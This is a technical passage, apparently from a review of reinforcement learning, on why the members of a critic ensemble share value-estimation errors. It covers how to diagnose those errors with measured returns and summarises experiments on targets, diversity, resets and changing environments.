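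With ten critics and 20 updates per step, AEA scored higher than REDQ on 10 of 14 simulated control tasks by the paper's main measure, averaged over ten runs. The paper plots the critics' value estimates and their disagreement during training, but it does not compare the estimates with returns. It states that critics trained on one replay buffer have correlated errors, but its proofs assume no such correlation. Higher scores and lower disagreement do not establish that AEA reduces overestimation in practice, though it may well do so.

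### Separating shared error from noisy returns

To check for shared error, a researcher first averages the members' residuals at each state and action. Averaging removes most of the member-specific error, but it does not reduce the noise in the return, because the same return enters every member's residual. The remaining noise therefore looks like an error that all the members share.

Noise in the measured returns can make independent errors look highly correlated, because every member is compared with the same returns. Suppose the members' errors are independent with variance 1, and the return noise has variance 25. Their residuals then have a correlation of 25/26, or about 0.96, and ten independent members would appear to have an effective ensemble size of about 1.04.

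Squaring the averaged residual does not separate shared error from return noise. With a shared error of 2 and return noise of standard deviation 5, the mean squared residual is 2² + 5² = 29, ignoring any remaining member-specific error. Without knowing the noise level, we cannot tell from this value whether the ensemble is wrong by 2, by 5 or not at all.

Two independent runs from the same state and action can play the part of the two anchors described earlier:

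1. Save the state of the simulator at a randomly chosen step.
2. Restore it, take the same action, follow the frozen policy and record the return.
3. Restore it again and repeat with fresh random numbers.
4. Subtract each return from the average prediction and multiply the two residuals.
5. Average the products over many steps.

If e is the error of the average prediction and n₁ and n₂ are the chance deviations of the two returns, the product is

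(e − n₁)(e − n₂) = e² − en₁ − en₂ + n₁n₂

The deviations are independent and average zero, so the last three terms average zero and the expected product is e², which is 4 in the example. If both runs used the same random numbers, the deviations would be identical and the expected product would be 29 again.

The method needs a lot of data when returns are noisy. In this example, if the noise is independent across runs, the variance of one product is 4 × 25 + 4 × 25 + 25 × 25 = 825, so its standard deviation is about 29. Averaging 10,000 products gives a standard error of 0.29, small enough to distinguish 4 from zero. For one important state, averaging the returns themselves takes fewer runs. After 100 runs, the average residual is 2 with a standard error of 0.5, which also shows the sign of the error.

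The product is more useful across many states, where errors of opposite sign can cancel in the average residual. If the ensemble's estimates are 2 too high in half of the states and 2 too low in the rest, the average residual is 0 but the average product is 4. Together, the two averages show whether the estimates are too high or too low on average and how large the errors are.

A little member-specific error remains in e because the ensemble is finite. If the member-specific errors are independent, they increase the product on average by the disagreement divided by K − 1. For the five members with a disagreement of 0.02, the increase is 0.02/4 = 0.005, which a researcher can subtract or ignore.

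### Systems that cannot be reset

Nobody can return a bus network or a walking robot to exactly the same state twice. In such systems, a researcher can look for errors that recur in similar situations by training a second model to predict the residuals:

1. Record the average prediction and the return at each step of many episodes under one fixed policy.
2. Set some whole episodes aside.
3. On the remaining episodes, fit a model that predicts the residual from features known when the agent acted, such as speed, load or time of day.
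4. On the episodes set aside, compare the model's squared error with that of always predicting a residual of zero.

The noise in a return comes from events after the action, so features known beforehand cannot predict it on average. If the model predicts the difference between returns and the ensemble's estimates on new episodes better than a constant prediction of zero, and by more than sampling error can explain, the ensemble has a systematic error.

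The size of the improvement on new episodes also gives a lower limit on the ensemble's mean squared error relative to the true values, apart from sampling error, because on average the improvement can't exceed that error. Suppose the ensemble is 2 too high for heavy loads and 2 too low for light loads, and the return noise has a standard deviation of 5. Always predicting zero gives a mean squared error of 29. A model that learned the pattern perfectly would reduce this to 25, and the improvement of 4 equals the ensemble's mean squared error. A model that learned only half of each error would reach 26, an improvement of 3.

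Whole episodes must be set aside because neighbouring steps share most of their future rewards. If one step of an episode were in the training set and the next in the test set, the model could partly memorise the noise and appear to have found an error. The features must also exclude anything that happened after the action.

Failure to predict the residuals is weaker evidence than success. There may be too little data, or the features may leave out a relevant variable. If the second model has the same inputs and design as the critics, it may miss the same distinctions. Giving it features that the critics never received makes the test stronger. For example, if the weight of a robot's load predicts the residuals but the critics receive no load measurement, they are all averaging over situations that their inputs do not distinguish.

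### What the returns leave unchecked

A measured return describes the policy that produced it. Q-learning is meant to estimate Q*, but an estimate can match Q^π while being almost 10 below Q*, as in the double Q-learning example where the agent stayed only 62% of the time. Even small changes to the policy matter. In the AEA experiments, the agent learned with randomly varied actions but was tested with the average action. Returns from such tests would not be a fair check on the critics, which predict the value of the varied behaviour. Older episodes in a replay buffer have the same problem because earlier policies produced them.

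The check also covers only the actions the agent takes, so it is more likely to find overestimates than underestimates. The agent is likely to choose an overvalued action, and the returns then expose the error. If all ensemble members undervalue a good action, the agent may never try it. In a simulator, a researcher can force the untried action once and then follow the usual policy, which measures Q^π for that action. Comparing the predicted difference in value between two actions with the measured difference tests for errors that could change which action the agent chooses. On a real machine, trying the action may be too dangerous.

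The policy rarely reaches some states, so these states receive few or no measurements, and averaging over many common states can hide errors in their value estimates. Rare outcomes are a problem even in common states. Suppose an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash that loses 1,000 points. This risk lowers the expected return by 1, but 100 runs have about a 90% chance of containing no crash. If all ensemble members ignore the risk, their predictions will agree with the measured returns whenever the runs contain no crash.

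Finally, a measured return leaves out any rewards that would have come after the run stopped. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the true value of an endless task is 100, but the return after 100 steps is only 63.4, so a perfect prediction would appear to be 36.6 too high. After 500 steps the missing part is only about 0.7, so researchers can run longer or leave out predictions made in the last few hundred steps of each episode. They could also estimate the missing part by adding the ensemble's own prediction at the cut-off, but this would bring any error the members share back into the measurement.

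## Experiments that change what the members share

Measured returns can show that all members of an ensemble are wrong about a state, but not why. To look for the cause, an experimenter can retrain the ensemble with one shared factor changed, such as the targets, the data, the starting weights, the network design or the policy that gathers the experience. For reward models, the factor could also be the pretraining seed, and in a changing environment, it could be the period the data come from. The experimenter then checks whether the average prediction moves and whether the members disagree more.

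Suppose five members trained on one data set predict about 10 for an action whose true value is 6. The experimenter retrains each member on its own data set, each as large as the original. Three possible outcomes are:

| New predictions | Average | Disagreement | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6 | 8 | The original data caused the error |
| 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 10 | 2 | The data affect single members, but something else caused the error in the average |
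| 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 | 10 | 0.02 | The data hardly matter, and the other common factors remain untested |

The average can also move by chance. In the first row its standard error is about 1.4, so the experimenter should repeat the whole comparison. The change may introduce new errors too. If the experimenter split the original data among the members, each would learn from only a fifth as much, and the average could move for that reason alone. Without measured returns or another anchor, the experimenter can tell from a move from 10 to 6 that the data matter, but not which average is closer to the truth.

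### How a shared pessimistic target can raise values

The most direct experiment on targets comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed data set and cannot try anything out. No later experience corrects an overvalued action, so many methods lower their estimates where the members disagree. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, compare two ways of doing this with a lower confidence bound, the members' mean minus their standard deviation:

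- **Shared targets.** Every member fits the observed reward plus γ times the lower confidence bound at the next state.
- **Independent targets.** Each member fits the reward plus γ times its own estimate, and the algorithm computes the lower confidence bound only afterwards.

Shared targets can push an estimate above what it would have been with no caution at all, even though they look more cautious. This happens because a network generalises, so fitting a value in one place changes its predictions elsewhere, sometimes in the opposite direction.

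Suppose an ensemble is trained on two recorded steps, A and B, with γ = 0.9. The standard deviation of the members' predictions is 1 at the state after A and 2 at the state after B. Suppose also that lowering B's target by 1 raises the prediction for the state after A by 1. The shared method subtracts 2 at the state after B, which lowers B's target by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and raises the prediction for the state after A by 1.8. Subtracting the standard deviation of 1 at that state leaves the prediction 0.8 higher than it would be without any pessimism.

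With independent targets, each member's random deviation passes through the same link before the standard deviation is taken across members. If the deviations at the two states are independent, the standard deviation after A is √(1² + 1.8²), or about 2.06. Subtracting it lowers the estimate. This method can't produce a bonus, because a standard deviation is never negative.

Ghasemipour and colleagues prove the general result for infinitely wide networks, whose training has an exact mathematical description. Let C be the matrix that describes how fitted values at the recorded steps affect predictions at the following states, and let B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + … . If d stands for the random part of a member's starting predictions that fitting leaves in place, the amounts subtracted are

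independent targets: standard deviation of (B d)

shared targets: B × (standard deviation of d)

The shared penalty can change sign because B can have negative entries. Apart from the penalty, the two methods give the same expected values, which depend on the recorded rewards and on C. If the rewards are unrepresentative or the network generalises badly, both methods keep the resulting error.

Ghasemipour and colleagues simulated small random problems with linear value functions to check that the effect does not require infinite networks. Each data set had 5 episodes of 5 steps, states and actions were vectors of 30 random numbers, and γ was 0.5. Out of 1,000 simulations, 221 gave a bonus instead of a penalty for at least one state and action, after excluding any in which learning might diverge. This shows that the fault is easy to produce, but not how often it affects realistic tasks.

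### MSG and the test of independent targets

Model Standard-deviation Gradients (MSG) gives each member a separate network and its own targets. It trains the policy to choose actions that maximize the members' mean value minus a multiple (usually 4 or 8) of their standard deviation. An optional term lowers the values of the policy's actions relative to the values of actions in the data.

The hardest tests used recorded runs of a four-legged robot wandering through a maze. The agent had to learn a route from one corner to the opposite one, and the only reward was a 1 near the goal. These are the normalised scores for the larger mazes, with IQL as the strongest earlier method:

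| Maze and data set | IQL | MSG, 4 members | MSG, 64 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, "play" | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, "diverse" | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, "play" | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, "diverse" | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

Ghasemipour and colleagues then changed only the targets, a two-line code change. Agents trained with shared targets failed completely on these mazes, with either 4 or 64 ensemble members and whether the target used the lower confidence bound or the members' lowest estimate. On easier walking and hopping tasks, four members with a shared lower confidence bound did worse than a single network. A shared minimum matched MSG when the ensemble had four members, but with 64 it did much worse on 7 of 12 data sets, while MSG's results stayed the same.

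Because little else changed, the failures are strong evidence that sharing the targets caused them. They are weaker evidence for hidden optimism, since excessive shared pessimism could also cause them. With a standard deviation of 1 at every state, positive links and γ = 0.99, the shared penalty builds up to 100 over a long path, as the shared error did in the chain of states, while independent deviations partly cancel. A penalty that large could easily keep an agent from pursuing a single distant reward of 1, and the scores do not distinguish this from misplaced optimism.

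The team also varied how much of the network the members shared, testing three kinds of ensemble that need less computation and whose members have some weights in common. On the mazes, these failed for most settings, even though each member kept its own targets. Shared targets are still used. For example, *GEM* (2026), another offline method, fits all its critics to one target.

### Averaged targets and separate samples in MeanQ

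MeanQ, the method in *Reducing Variance in Temporal-Difference Value Estimation via Ensemble of Deep Networks*, does share its targets, and it works well. Its five members explore with one policy and store their experience in one replay buffer. For each update:

1. Each member draws its own random sample from the buffer, favouring experiences on which its own error was large.
2. The algorithm averages all five predictions for every action in the next state, and takes the highest average to build the target.
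3. Each member fits the targets for its own sample.

After 100,000 steps of play, MeanQ beat the ensemble method SUNRISE in 16 of 26 Atari games, and its normalised score was 68% higher on average. This result seems to contradict the maze experiments, because SUNRISE computes a separate target for each member, but MeanQ's target does not use the spread between members and so has no penalty that could change sign. The two methods also differed in more than their targets. SUNRISE gives uncertain targets less weight, and it used delayed copies of the networks and rewards from three steps, while MeanQ used neither.

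The bias tests are more useful here because they compare predictions at the start of a game with measured returns. The paper compares MeanQ with Ensemble-DQN, whose members share their samples as well as their targets. Separate sampling gave higher scores and less variation between runs. It also brought the bias closer to zero, except in the version of MeanQ that used delayed copies.

Those delayed copies are also a common factor. They stabilize DQN's learning but leave its targets out of date. In the MeanQ experiments, removing the delay from DQN increased overestimation so much that it often left the plotted range. Removing it from MeanQ raised bias and variance slightly at first, but both then fell below those of the delayed version. This suggests that the delay added to an error that all five members shared, although removing it also changed the agent's policy and therefore its data.

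Two control experiments ruled out simpler explanations for MeanQ's scores. A single learner built from five parallel networks, trained jointly on their averaged output, did no better than an ordinary one. Giving an ordinary learner five times as many updates made it perform worse.

The paper's closing remark is that a simple average cannot help learners that use tables or linear functions. Suppose three tables share samples and targets. They value an action at 4, 6 and 8, their target is 10, and each moves halfway towards it. They reach 7, 8 and 9, so their average moves from 6 to 8. A single table that starts at 6 also reaches 8. The average of the tables therefore behaves exactly like one table and makes the same errors. The average of several trained neural networks differs from any one network, so this equivalence does not hold for them.

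*Ensemble-MIX* (2025) describes random starting weights and distinct samples as standard ways to make members differ. In *Multi-Actor Multi-Critic Deep Deterministic Reinforcement Learning with a Novel Q-Ensemble Method* (2025), each critic trains on its own sample but takes its target from all the critics together. These measures don't correct a misleading buffer, because separate random samples from it are misleading in the same way.

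### Members that converge on one representation

Ensemble members may become similar despite having different samples and starting weights. In *Preventing Value Function Collapse in Ensemble Q-Learning by Maximizing Representation Diversity*, Sheikh and Bölöni (2020) trained two networks of different widths to reproduce a sine wave, using different seeds, sample sizes and learning rates. They compared the networks with centred kernel alignment, a measure of whether two networks treat the same pairs of examples as similar. The similarity of the outputs rose from 0% before training to 98% afterwards.

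They found the same convergence in Q-learning. In ensembles of two networks, the outputs were more than 96% similar in almost all cases. During one run on the game Catcher, they measured similarity every 500 episodes and highlighted two points where it was high and two where it was low. The agent's scores were lower at the high-similarity points.

High similarity is not itself a sign of shared error, because two networks that have both learned a sine wave correctly must have similar outputs. Constant shifts also don't affect the measure, so a network whose values are all too high by 4 would appear identical to an accurate one.

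Sheikh and Bölöni added a term to the training loss that rewards inequality between the networks, to keep them from becoming too similar. They tried five versions of the term, four of them based on economic measures of inequality such as the Gini coefficient. Instead of incomes, they compared the size of each network's weights, expressed as a single number. Output similarity fell to around 90%. In two of three games, the best versions outscored the ordinary ensembles, scoring at least 50% higher in one and at least twice as high in the other.

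Weight size is only a rough measure of what a network has learned. In a network with the usual rectified units, doubling one layer's weights and biases and halving the next layer's weights changes the total size but leaves the predictions the same. The added term also had an advantage because the experimenters tuned its strength for each game, choosing from four values. Since they reported scores rather than value errors, the gains could reflect better exploration or easier training as well as a smaller shared error.

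A second set of runs did the opposite, giving all members the same starting weights. In Catcher and the helicopter game PixelCopter, the ordinary ensembles did about as well as before. So different starting weights had contributed little to their performance, which fits the finding that the networks soon become alike anyway.

### Diversifying the members' gradients

An, Moon and colleagues (2021) acted on the predictions more directly in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*. They started from SAC-N, a version of soft actor-critic for fixed data sets that uses the lowest of N critics' estimates. If the estimates are normally distributed, the lowest is on average about 0.6 standard deviations below the mean with 2 critics, 1.6 with 10 and 3.0 with 500. Adding critics therefore increases the penalty for disagreement, but slowly. On some data sets for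 a hopping robot, SAC-N needed 200 to 500 critics.

An and colleagues traced this to the critics' gradients, meaning how each critic's prediction changes with small changes to the action. Training makes the critics agree on the recorded actions. If their gradients also point the same way, the critics agree on nearby unrecorded actions too, and the penalty on those actions is too small.

Suppose two critics both predict a value of 10 for a recorded action, and their predictions rise by 5.0 and 5.2 for each unit of extra force. For an unrecorded action with one more unit of force, they predict 15.0 and 15.2, so even the lower estimate rates it much higher than the recorded action. If one critic's prediction fell by 5 instead, the two would predict 15 and 5, and the lower estimate would steer the policy away from the unrecorded action.

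EDAC adds the average similarity between the critics' gradients to the training loss, so the critics learn to differ in how they extrapolate. They all still fit the same target. On the hopping tasks, EDAC matched SAC-N's results with fewer than 50 critics. Its average score over 18 data sets was 85.2, against 84.5 for SAC-N, so on these tasks diversity mostly reduced computation. The difference was larger on a data set of only 5,000 steps recorded from people using a robotic hand to turn a pen, where EDAC scored 52.1 and SAC-N scored 9.5.

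These good results with shared targets are hard to reconcile with the failures that Ghasemipour and colleagues found in ensembles of 64 members. Tuning may explain part of the difference, since the number of critics SAC-N needed varied greatly between data sets. The two teams also used different implementations.

### Whether forced diversity reaches the shared error

One objection to forcing members apart is that it adds member-specific error without changing the shared error. If the five members near 10 are pushed to 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, their disagreement rises from 0.02 to 2. Their average is still 10, which is 4 too high, and the average squared error of a single member rises from 16.02 to 18.

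A method that uses the lowest estimate would then use 8 instead of 9.8, which is closer to the true value of 6. But the size of this correction depends on how hard the designer pushes the members apart, not on the size of their error. If the true value were 10, the same push would make an accurate estimate 2 too low.

Defenders of the diversity term can reply that pushing members apart shows whether their agreement was fragile. If members can move far apart and still fit the data equally well, the data never determined the answer, and the earlier agreement came from the shared design or training procedure. If they can separate only by fitting the data worse, the data and targets do support the agreement. An experimenter can tell these cases apart by measuring the fitting error before and after adding the diversity term.

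EDAC's results support this reply for actions close to the recorded ones. Critics with different slopes there could still support good policies, so their earlier agreement about unrecorded actions had little basis in the data. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the diversity term with improving uncertainty estimates, and *UACER* (2025) uses a diversified ensemble to stabilise training against an adversary.

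The objection still holds for the recorded actions, because the critics agree on them by design, as they do with randomised priors. Ghasemipour and colleagues also found limits to what an ensemble can infer about actions missing from the data. When the data came only from experts, MSG needed its extra term to keep the values of other actions low, because the critics had no examples of bad actions to learn from.

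### Members that gather their own experience

Giving each member its own behaviour should make the ensemble's data more varied. Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, found that it can also make the members worse. They trained ten complete networks with Bootstrapped DQN on 55 Atari games. Each member controlled about a tenth of the episodes, had its own targets and learned from all the members' data. They compared the members with a single agent that had the same total amount of experience.

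In most games and in three of four simulated robot tasks, a member acting alone scored lower than the single agent. Letting the members vote on each action, or averaging their actions in the robot tasks, often made up for the loss, but not always. Much of the loss therefore probably came from errors that differed between members. Where voting or averaging did not help enough, the members may have shared errors, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

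To find the cause, Lin and colleagues trained pairs of agents on identical samples from one buffer. In each pair, an active agent controlled 90% of the episodes and a passive agent controlled the other 10%. The passive agent did much worse than the active one, with a shortfall similar to the ensemble members'. Since both agents had the same data, poor coverage of the game cannot explain the gap. The passive agent probably did worse because few of the samples showed the results of its own choices, so its errors about them went uncorrected.

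The obvious remedies had mixed results:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Larger replay buffer | Helped on two robot tasks, but rarely in the Atari games tested |
| At least half of each member's samples from its own episodes | Did not close the gap |
| Fewer members, or more shared layers | Better individual members, but less benefit from voting |
| Each network also learns to predict the other members' values | Better individual members and better combined policies |

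In the last of these, each network keeps its own value function and uses the extra predictions only to improve its internal representation. This reduced the gap from about 3,000 points to about 500 on a simulated humanoid with a small buffer.

These findings make any test that varies the behaviour policy harder to interpret. If members gather their own data and the average prediction changes, the cause may be that the new data removed a shared error, or that each member now learns mainly from actions it would not choose. Comparing members that share a buffer with members that each have a full-sized buffer of their own episodes would separate these explanations, but would require K times as much experience.

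A similar problem arises in *Structure-Conditioned Actor-Critic Branches for Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains several policies with different connections removed from their networks. The policies visit different states, so their critics learn from different data and can arrive at different values. The method uses these differences as one sign that a policy is new and worth keeping. As a test for shared error, it changes the policy's structure and the critic's data together. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could train a critic for each policy on the pooled data, then train critics for a single policy on each policy's data separately.

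## Experiments on changing targets, data and environments

Ensemble members can also share an error because the correct values have changed. If all the members learn a value at about the same time and the correct value then changes, their estimates are all out of date.

The moving targets and shifting data described earlier matter here, as do changes in the environment itself, such as a motor wearing out or another agent learning new behaviour. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that improving a policy also changes its true value function, so estimates of Q^π go out of date even in a fixed environment. Fu and colleagues found that moving targets and shifting data did little harm when tested separately on small problems, but the environments in those tests never changed.

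### How far the members lag behind

A short calculation, separate from the experiments, shows how members come to share a lag. Let e be a member's error. In each round the true value falls by c, which raises the error to e + c. The member then closes a fraction α of the gap, leaving (1 − α)(e + c). The error stops changing when this equals e, which gives

e = c(1 − α)/α

With c = 0.05 and α = 0.1, every member settles 0.45 too high, regardless of the size of the ensemble. Each round also multiplies the difference between any two members by 0.9, so members that start 10 apart are only 0.05 apart after 50 rounds, but the error of 0.45 remains.

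Averaging one member's last ten snapshots makes the lag worse. If the program saves a snapshot after every update, the snapshots are 4.5 updates old on average, which adds 4.5 × 0.05 = 0.225. The table adds random noise with standard deviation 1 to each target, independent between members and updates:

| Estimate | Lag | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One member, α = 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Average of one member's last ten snapshots, α = 0.1 | 0.675 | 0.20 |
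| Average of ten members, α = 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Average of ten members, α = 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |

Averaging the snapshots makes the curve smoother but increases its lag. Averaged-DQN's copies are many updates apart, so at the same rate of change they would add more lag than these snapshots do.

The last row shows how an ensemble could help. The average of ten fast members has a ninth of the slow member's lag and is also less noisy, because averaging removes much of the noise that fast learning adds. This works only if the noise differs between members. If all ten fitted the same noisy targets, the standard deviation would be 0.58.

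Members with different learning rates would also reveal the lag. With α = 0.1 and α = 0.5, two members settle 0.40 apart. Dividing 0.40 by 1/0.1 − 1/0.5 = 8 recovers c = 0.05, and the formula then gives each member's lag without knowledge of the true value. This is consistent with Afrin and Shihab's proof, which allows for assumptions about the structure of the errors. The method relies on the strong assumptions that the value changes steadily and that the two members' errors differ only in lag. A neural network's estimates approach their targets at different speeds in different states, so the method would at best give a rough estimate.

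### Damage from early training

Lag disappears soon after the true values stop changing, but early training can have effects that last much longer. Igl and colleagues showed this by training image classifiers for 2,500 passes through CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. They altered the data during the first 1,000 passes, then used the full, correct data for the other 1,500.

| Alteration in the first 1,000 passes | Counterpart in reinforcement learning |
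|---|---|
| Few pictures at first, with more added after each pass | New states that a better policy reaches |
| Fixed wrong labels, gradually corrected | Consistent bias in a critic |
| Wrong labels redrawn on every pass, gradually corrected | Fluctuating errors in a critic |

All three alterations left the final accuracy on the training pictures almost unchanged but considerably reduced accuracy on new pictures. Extra training on correct data did not repair this, so a small training error does not rule out such damage. However, the experiment used single networks. Networks damaged in this way might make mistakes on different pictures, in which case averaging would remove some of the harm.

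The proposed remedy, ITER, periodically trains a fresh network to copy the current network's outputs, then replaces the current network with the fresh one. ITER improved scores on game levels that the agent had not seen in training. But the fresh network also copies errors in the outputs. If the old network's values were 4 too high on the training data, the fresh network's values would start out 4 too high as well.

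In reinforcement learning, early mistakes also affect what data the agent collects next. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) let SAC collect 100 steps of experience with a simulated four-legged robot and then made 100,000 updates on those steps alone. The agent then trained normally but had not recovered after almost a million new steps. Its second critic did not prevent the damage.

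The next experiment tested whether the poor performance of an agent that made nine updates per step came from its networks or its data. A new agent with fresh weights, given the failing agent's replay buffer, learned quickly and approached the best possible performance. The buffer therefore contained enough information, and the old networks had failed to learn from it.

Nikishin and colleagues then reset some or all of the network layers periodically while keeping the replay buffer. On a set of simulated robot tasks, this raised SAC's average over the middle half of the scores from 501 to 656. For DrQ, which learns from images, the average rose from 569 to 762. In one DrQ run without resets, the critics' estimates grew far too high despite double Q-learning and did not return to normal even after hundreds of thousands of steps. Resets helped even when the new weights came from the same random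 seed, which suggests that the training history caused the problem. Members of an ensemble usually share most of that history.

Long training can also reduce a network's ability to learn new things, an effect called loss of plasticity. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an early version of a 2024 *Nature* paper by Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, found severe losses in networks that learned thousands of image-classification tasks one after another. Its remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a few selected units during ordinary training. These tasks switched abruptly, and *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) notes that the evidence for the effect comes from rapid changes. A policy that improves slowly may cause less loss of plasticity.

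Researchers have not settled on one cause of plasticity loss. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) analyses shifting data and bootstrapped targets separately and derives two mechanisms. In one, the network loses the ability to adjust its predictions for different inputs independently, and in the other, its training signal fades. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) reports several independent mechanisms, so fixing one may not stop the others.

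Larger networks reduce the loss of plasticity, but *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) could not eliminate it even with networks too big for a single graphics processor. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026), early data harmed small networks most, and these networks also reused more of the same units for later data. An ensemble of ten small networks may therefore be more vulnerable than one large network, because averaging gives no member spare units. Neither study compared the two directly.

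### Resetting the members in turn

A reset costs the agent its skills until it has relearned them. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents*, spread the resets across an ensemble so that some trained members always remain:

1. Several agents, each with its own policy and critics, learn from one replay buffer.
2. At regular intervals, the program resets one agent, taking them in turn.
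3. In each state, every agent proposes an action. The agent that has gone longest without a reset estimates the value of each proposal.
4. The program picks a proposal at random, giving higher-valued ones a better chance.

On a simulated running humanoid, each ordinary reset returned performance to its starting level, while the ensemble's performance had no large drop. In three tasks with hazards to avoid, the ensemble also had much lower safety costs during training than ordinary resets.

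Kim and colleagues removed the resets to test whether the ensemble alone was enough. Performance on small maze tasks fell, most of all in a maze with four rooms. Using four members instead of two improved the full method on these mazes, so both the resets and the ensemble contributed.

Relying on the oldest member to judge actions may be a weakness, because that member has trained on old data the longest. If it undervalues a good action that a recently reset member has found, the agent will rarely try that action. The resets also make disagreement harder to interpret. A member that has just been reset gives nearly random values, so disagreement jumps even if the environment and the other members' accuracy have not changed.

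Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva (2025), in *AltNet*, found that performance still dropped sharply under Kim and colleagues' method when it made only one update per step. Their alternative uses two networks, one of which acts while the other trains on the same experience. At each switch, the acting network is reset and the trained one takes over. This removed the drops and gave the best average performance in seven of eight combinations of task and update rate.

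Two further tests suggest that the resets matter more than the number of networks. Increasing the number of networks from two to four did not improve performance. Performance on a running task declined when resets stopped after 400,000 steps. The first result differs from Kim and colleagues' maze results, perhaps because the mazes require more exploration. Both teams measured returns, so it is unclear how much shared value error the resets removed.

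### When the environment changes

Lee and Lee (2025), in *GB-DQN*, argue that members trained on the same moving target drift together. They tested several methods on Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, and on MountainCar, the underpowered car in a valley. During 600 episodes they changed physical properties such as gravity and mass at episodes 150, 250 and 350, with a reset at 450. Each result is a mean and standard deviation over five runs, and higher is better:

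| Method | Acrobot | MountainCar |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | −154.8 (85.6) | −176.3 (9.4) |
| Ensemble-DQN | −166.3 (97.4) | −200.0 (19.2) |
| DQN with a short replay buffer | −149.6 (85.7) | −182.2 (13.3) |
| DQN with resets | −264.6 (130.8) | −193.2 (7.5) |
| GB-DQN | −140.2 (88.5) | −173.7 (17.5) |

The ensemble did worse than a single DQN on both tasks, but on Acrobot the difference is tiny compared with the variation between runs. Lee and Lee write that on MountainCar the ensemble always scored −200, the worst possible score, which contradicts the standard deviation of 19.2 in their table. If the text is right, the ensemble never reached the goal in the final results. They conclude that all the ensemble's members settled on the same bad policy, but failure to explore after a change could produce the same scores.

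Old data are another possible explanation. The Acrobot buffer held 50,000 steps and an episode lasts at most 500, so experience from before a change stayed in the buffer for at least 100 episodes. The first changes came 100 episodes apart. Suppose a change lowers an action's value from 10 to 6 while 70% of the samples still come from before it. Ensemble members that fit the average will all predict 8.8, and adding more members will not reduce the error.

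After a change, GB-DQN freezes its existing networks and trains a new one to predict the gap between their combined estimate and the bootstrapped target. It then adds the new network's scaled output to the combined estimate. The correction therefore acts on the error the networks share, whereas averaging reduces only errors that differ between them. But the old networks also compute the target, so errors in their estimates of later states can remain after the correction. The experiments added new networks at scheduled changes, whereas a deployed system would have to detect each change first.

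### Choosing members by recent reliability

Another approach is to combine different learning rules and rely on whichever suits current conditions. Jang and Kim (2025), in *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants*, built such an ensemble, ACED-DQN, from five versions of DQN. One was ordinary DQN, and the others used double Q-learning, separate estimates of state and action value, random noise in the weights, or a prediction of the whole distribution of returns.

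The method gives more weight to members with lower recent training loss, smooths the weights over time, and acts on the weighted average of the members' values. It also sends each stored experience to one member, favouring members with a low loss on it. This is meant to avoid the problem Lin and colleagues found when members learned mostly from each other's behaviour.

Jang and Kim tested ACED-DQN on 26 Atari games, each lasting a million steps. Every 200,000 steps they changed the goal of the game, the chance that a random action replaced the agent's choice, or both. When they trained the five versions separately under each set of conditions, no version was best in all of them. In the main comparison, ACED-DQN won 50.5% of the time. An ensemble with the same weighting but identical members won 22.6%, and SUNRISE won 16.3%.

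Choosing members by reliability may have contributed little to the gain. Jang and Kim found similar performance when they replaced the reliability weighting with a random choice of member, and they attribute much of the gain to training diverse members on separately allocated experience. Different learning rules can have different biases, which may partly cancel, but the experiment compared scores and did not measure value errors.

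Training loss is also a poor guide to which member is accurate, for the same reason that Bellman errors are. After a change, a member that still fits old samples well could have a low loss and receive a large weight. Weights based on recent measured returns would avoid this problem but would need more data.

### Several agents learning together

When several agents learn at once, each is part of the others' environment. Suppose two delivery robots share a corridor, and using it is worth 10 to robot A if robot B stays out and 0 otherwise. As B learns, its chance of staying out falls steadily from 80% to 30%, so the corridor's true value to A falls from 8 to 3. If A's replay buffer covers this period evenly, ensemble members that fit the buffer's average will all predict 5.5, which is 2.5 above the current value.

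The error can then feed back into the environment. Robot A keeps entering the corridor, B adapts, and the true value changes again. For a fair comparison with measured returns, a researcher has to freeze both robots' policies at the same time, and the result applies only to that pair of policies.

Experiments with changing targets, data or environments usually measure performance or the state of the networks. *PRIME* (2026) trains a team of drones to provide emergency network coverage under conditions that change in phases, and resets neurons that have become inactive. About 10–20% of its neurons were inactive during training, compared with 40–45% for MAPPO, a common method for training teams of agents. These figures suggest that changing conditions can impair several learners together, but they do not measure errors in the learners' value estimates.

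A learning opponent creates a similar difficulty. *UACER* notes that earlier critic ensembles were designed mainly for stationary settings, and that value estimates fluctuate strongly when an adversary interferes. In its method, the effect of the critics' uncertainty on their combined estimate varies over time. This can adjust for noisy estimates, but if the adversary changes strategy and all the critics keep predicting the old outcome, their low disagreement will not reveal the error.

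### Signed error over a moving time window

Four diagnostics can help to detect errors caused by change. The simplest follows the residual, the prediction minus the measured return, through training:

1. At regular intervals, freeze copies of the policy and the ensemble.
2. Run fresh episodes from the same set of starting states each time, and average the residuals with their signs.
3. Average the latest few results, and record whether the measured returns rose or fell over that period.

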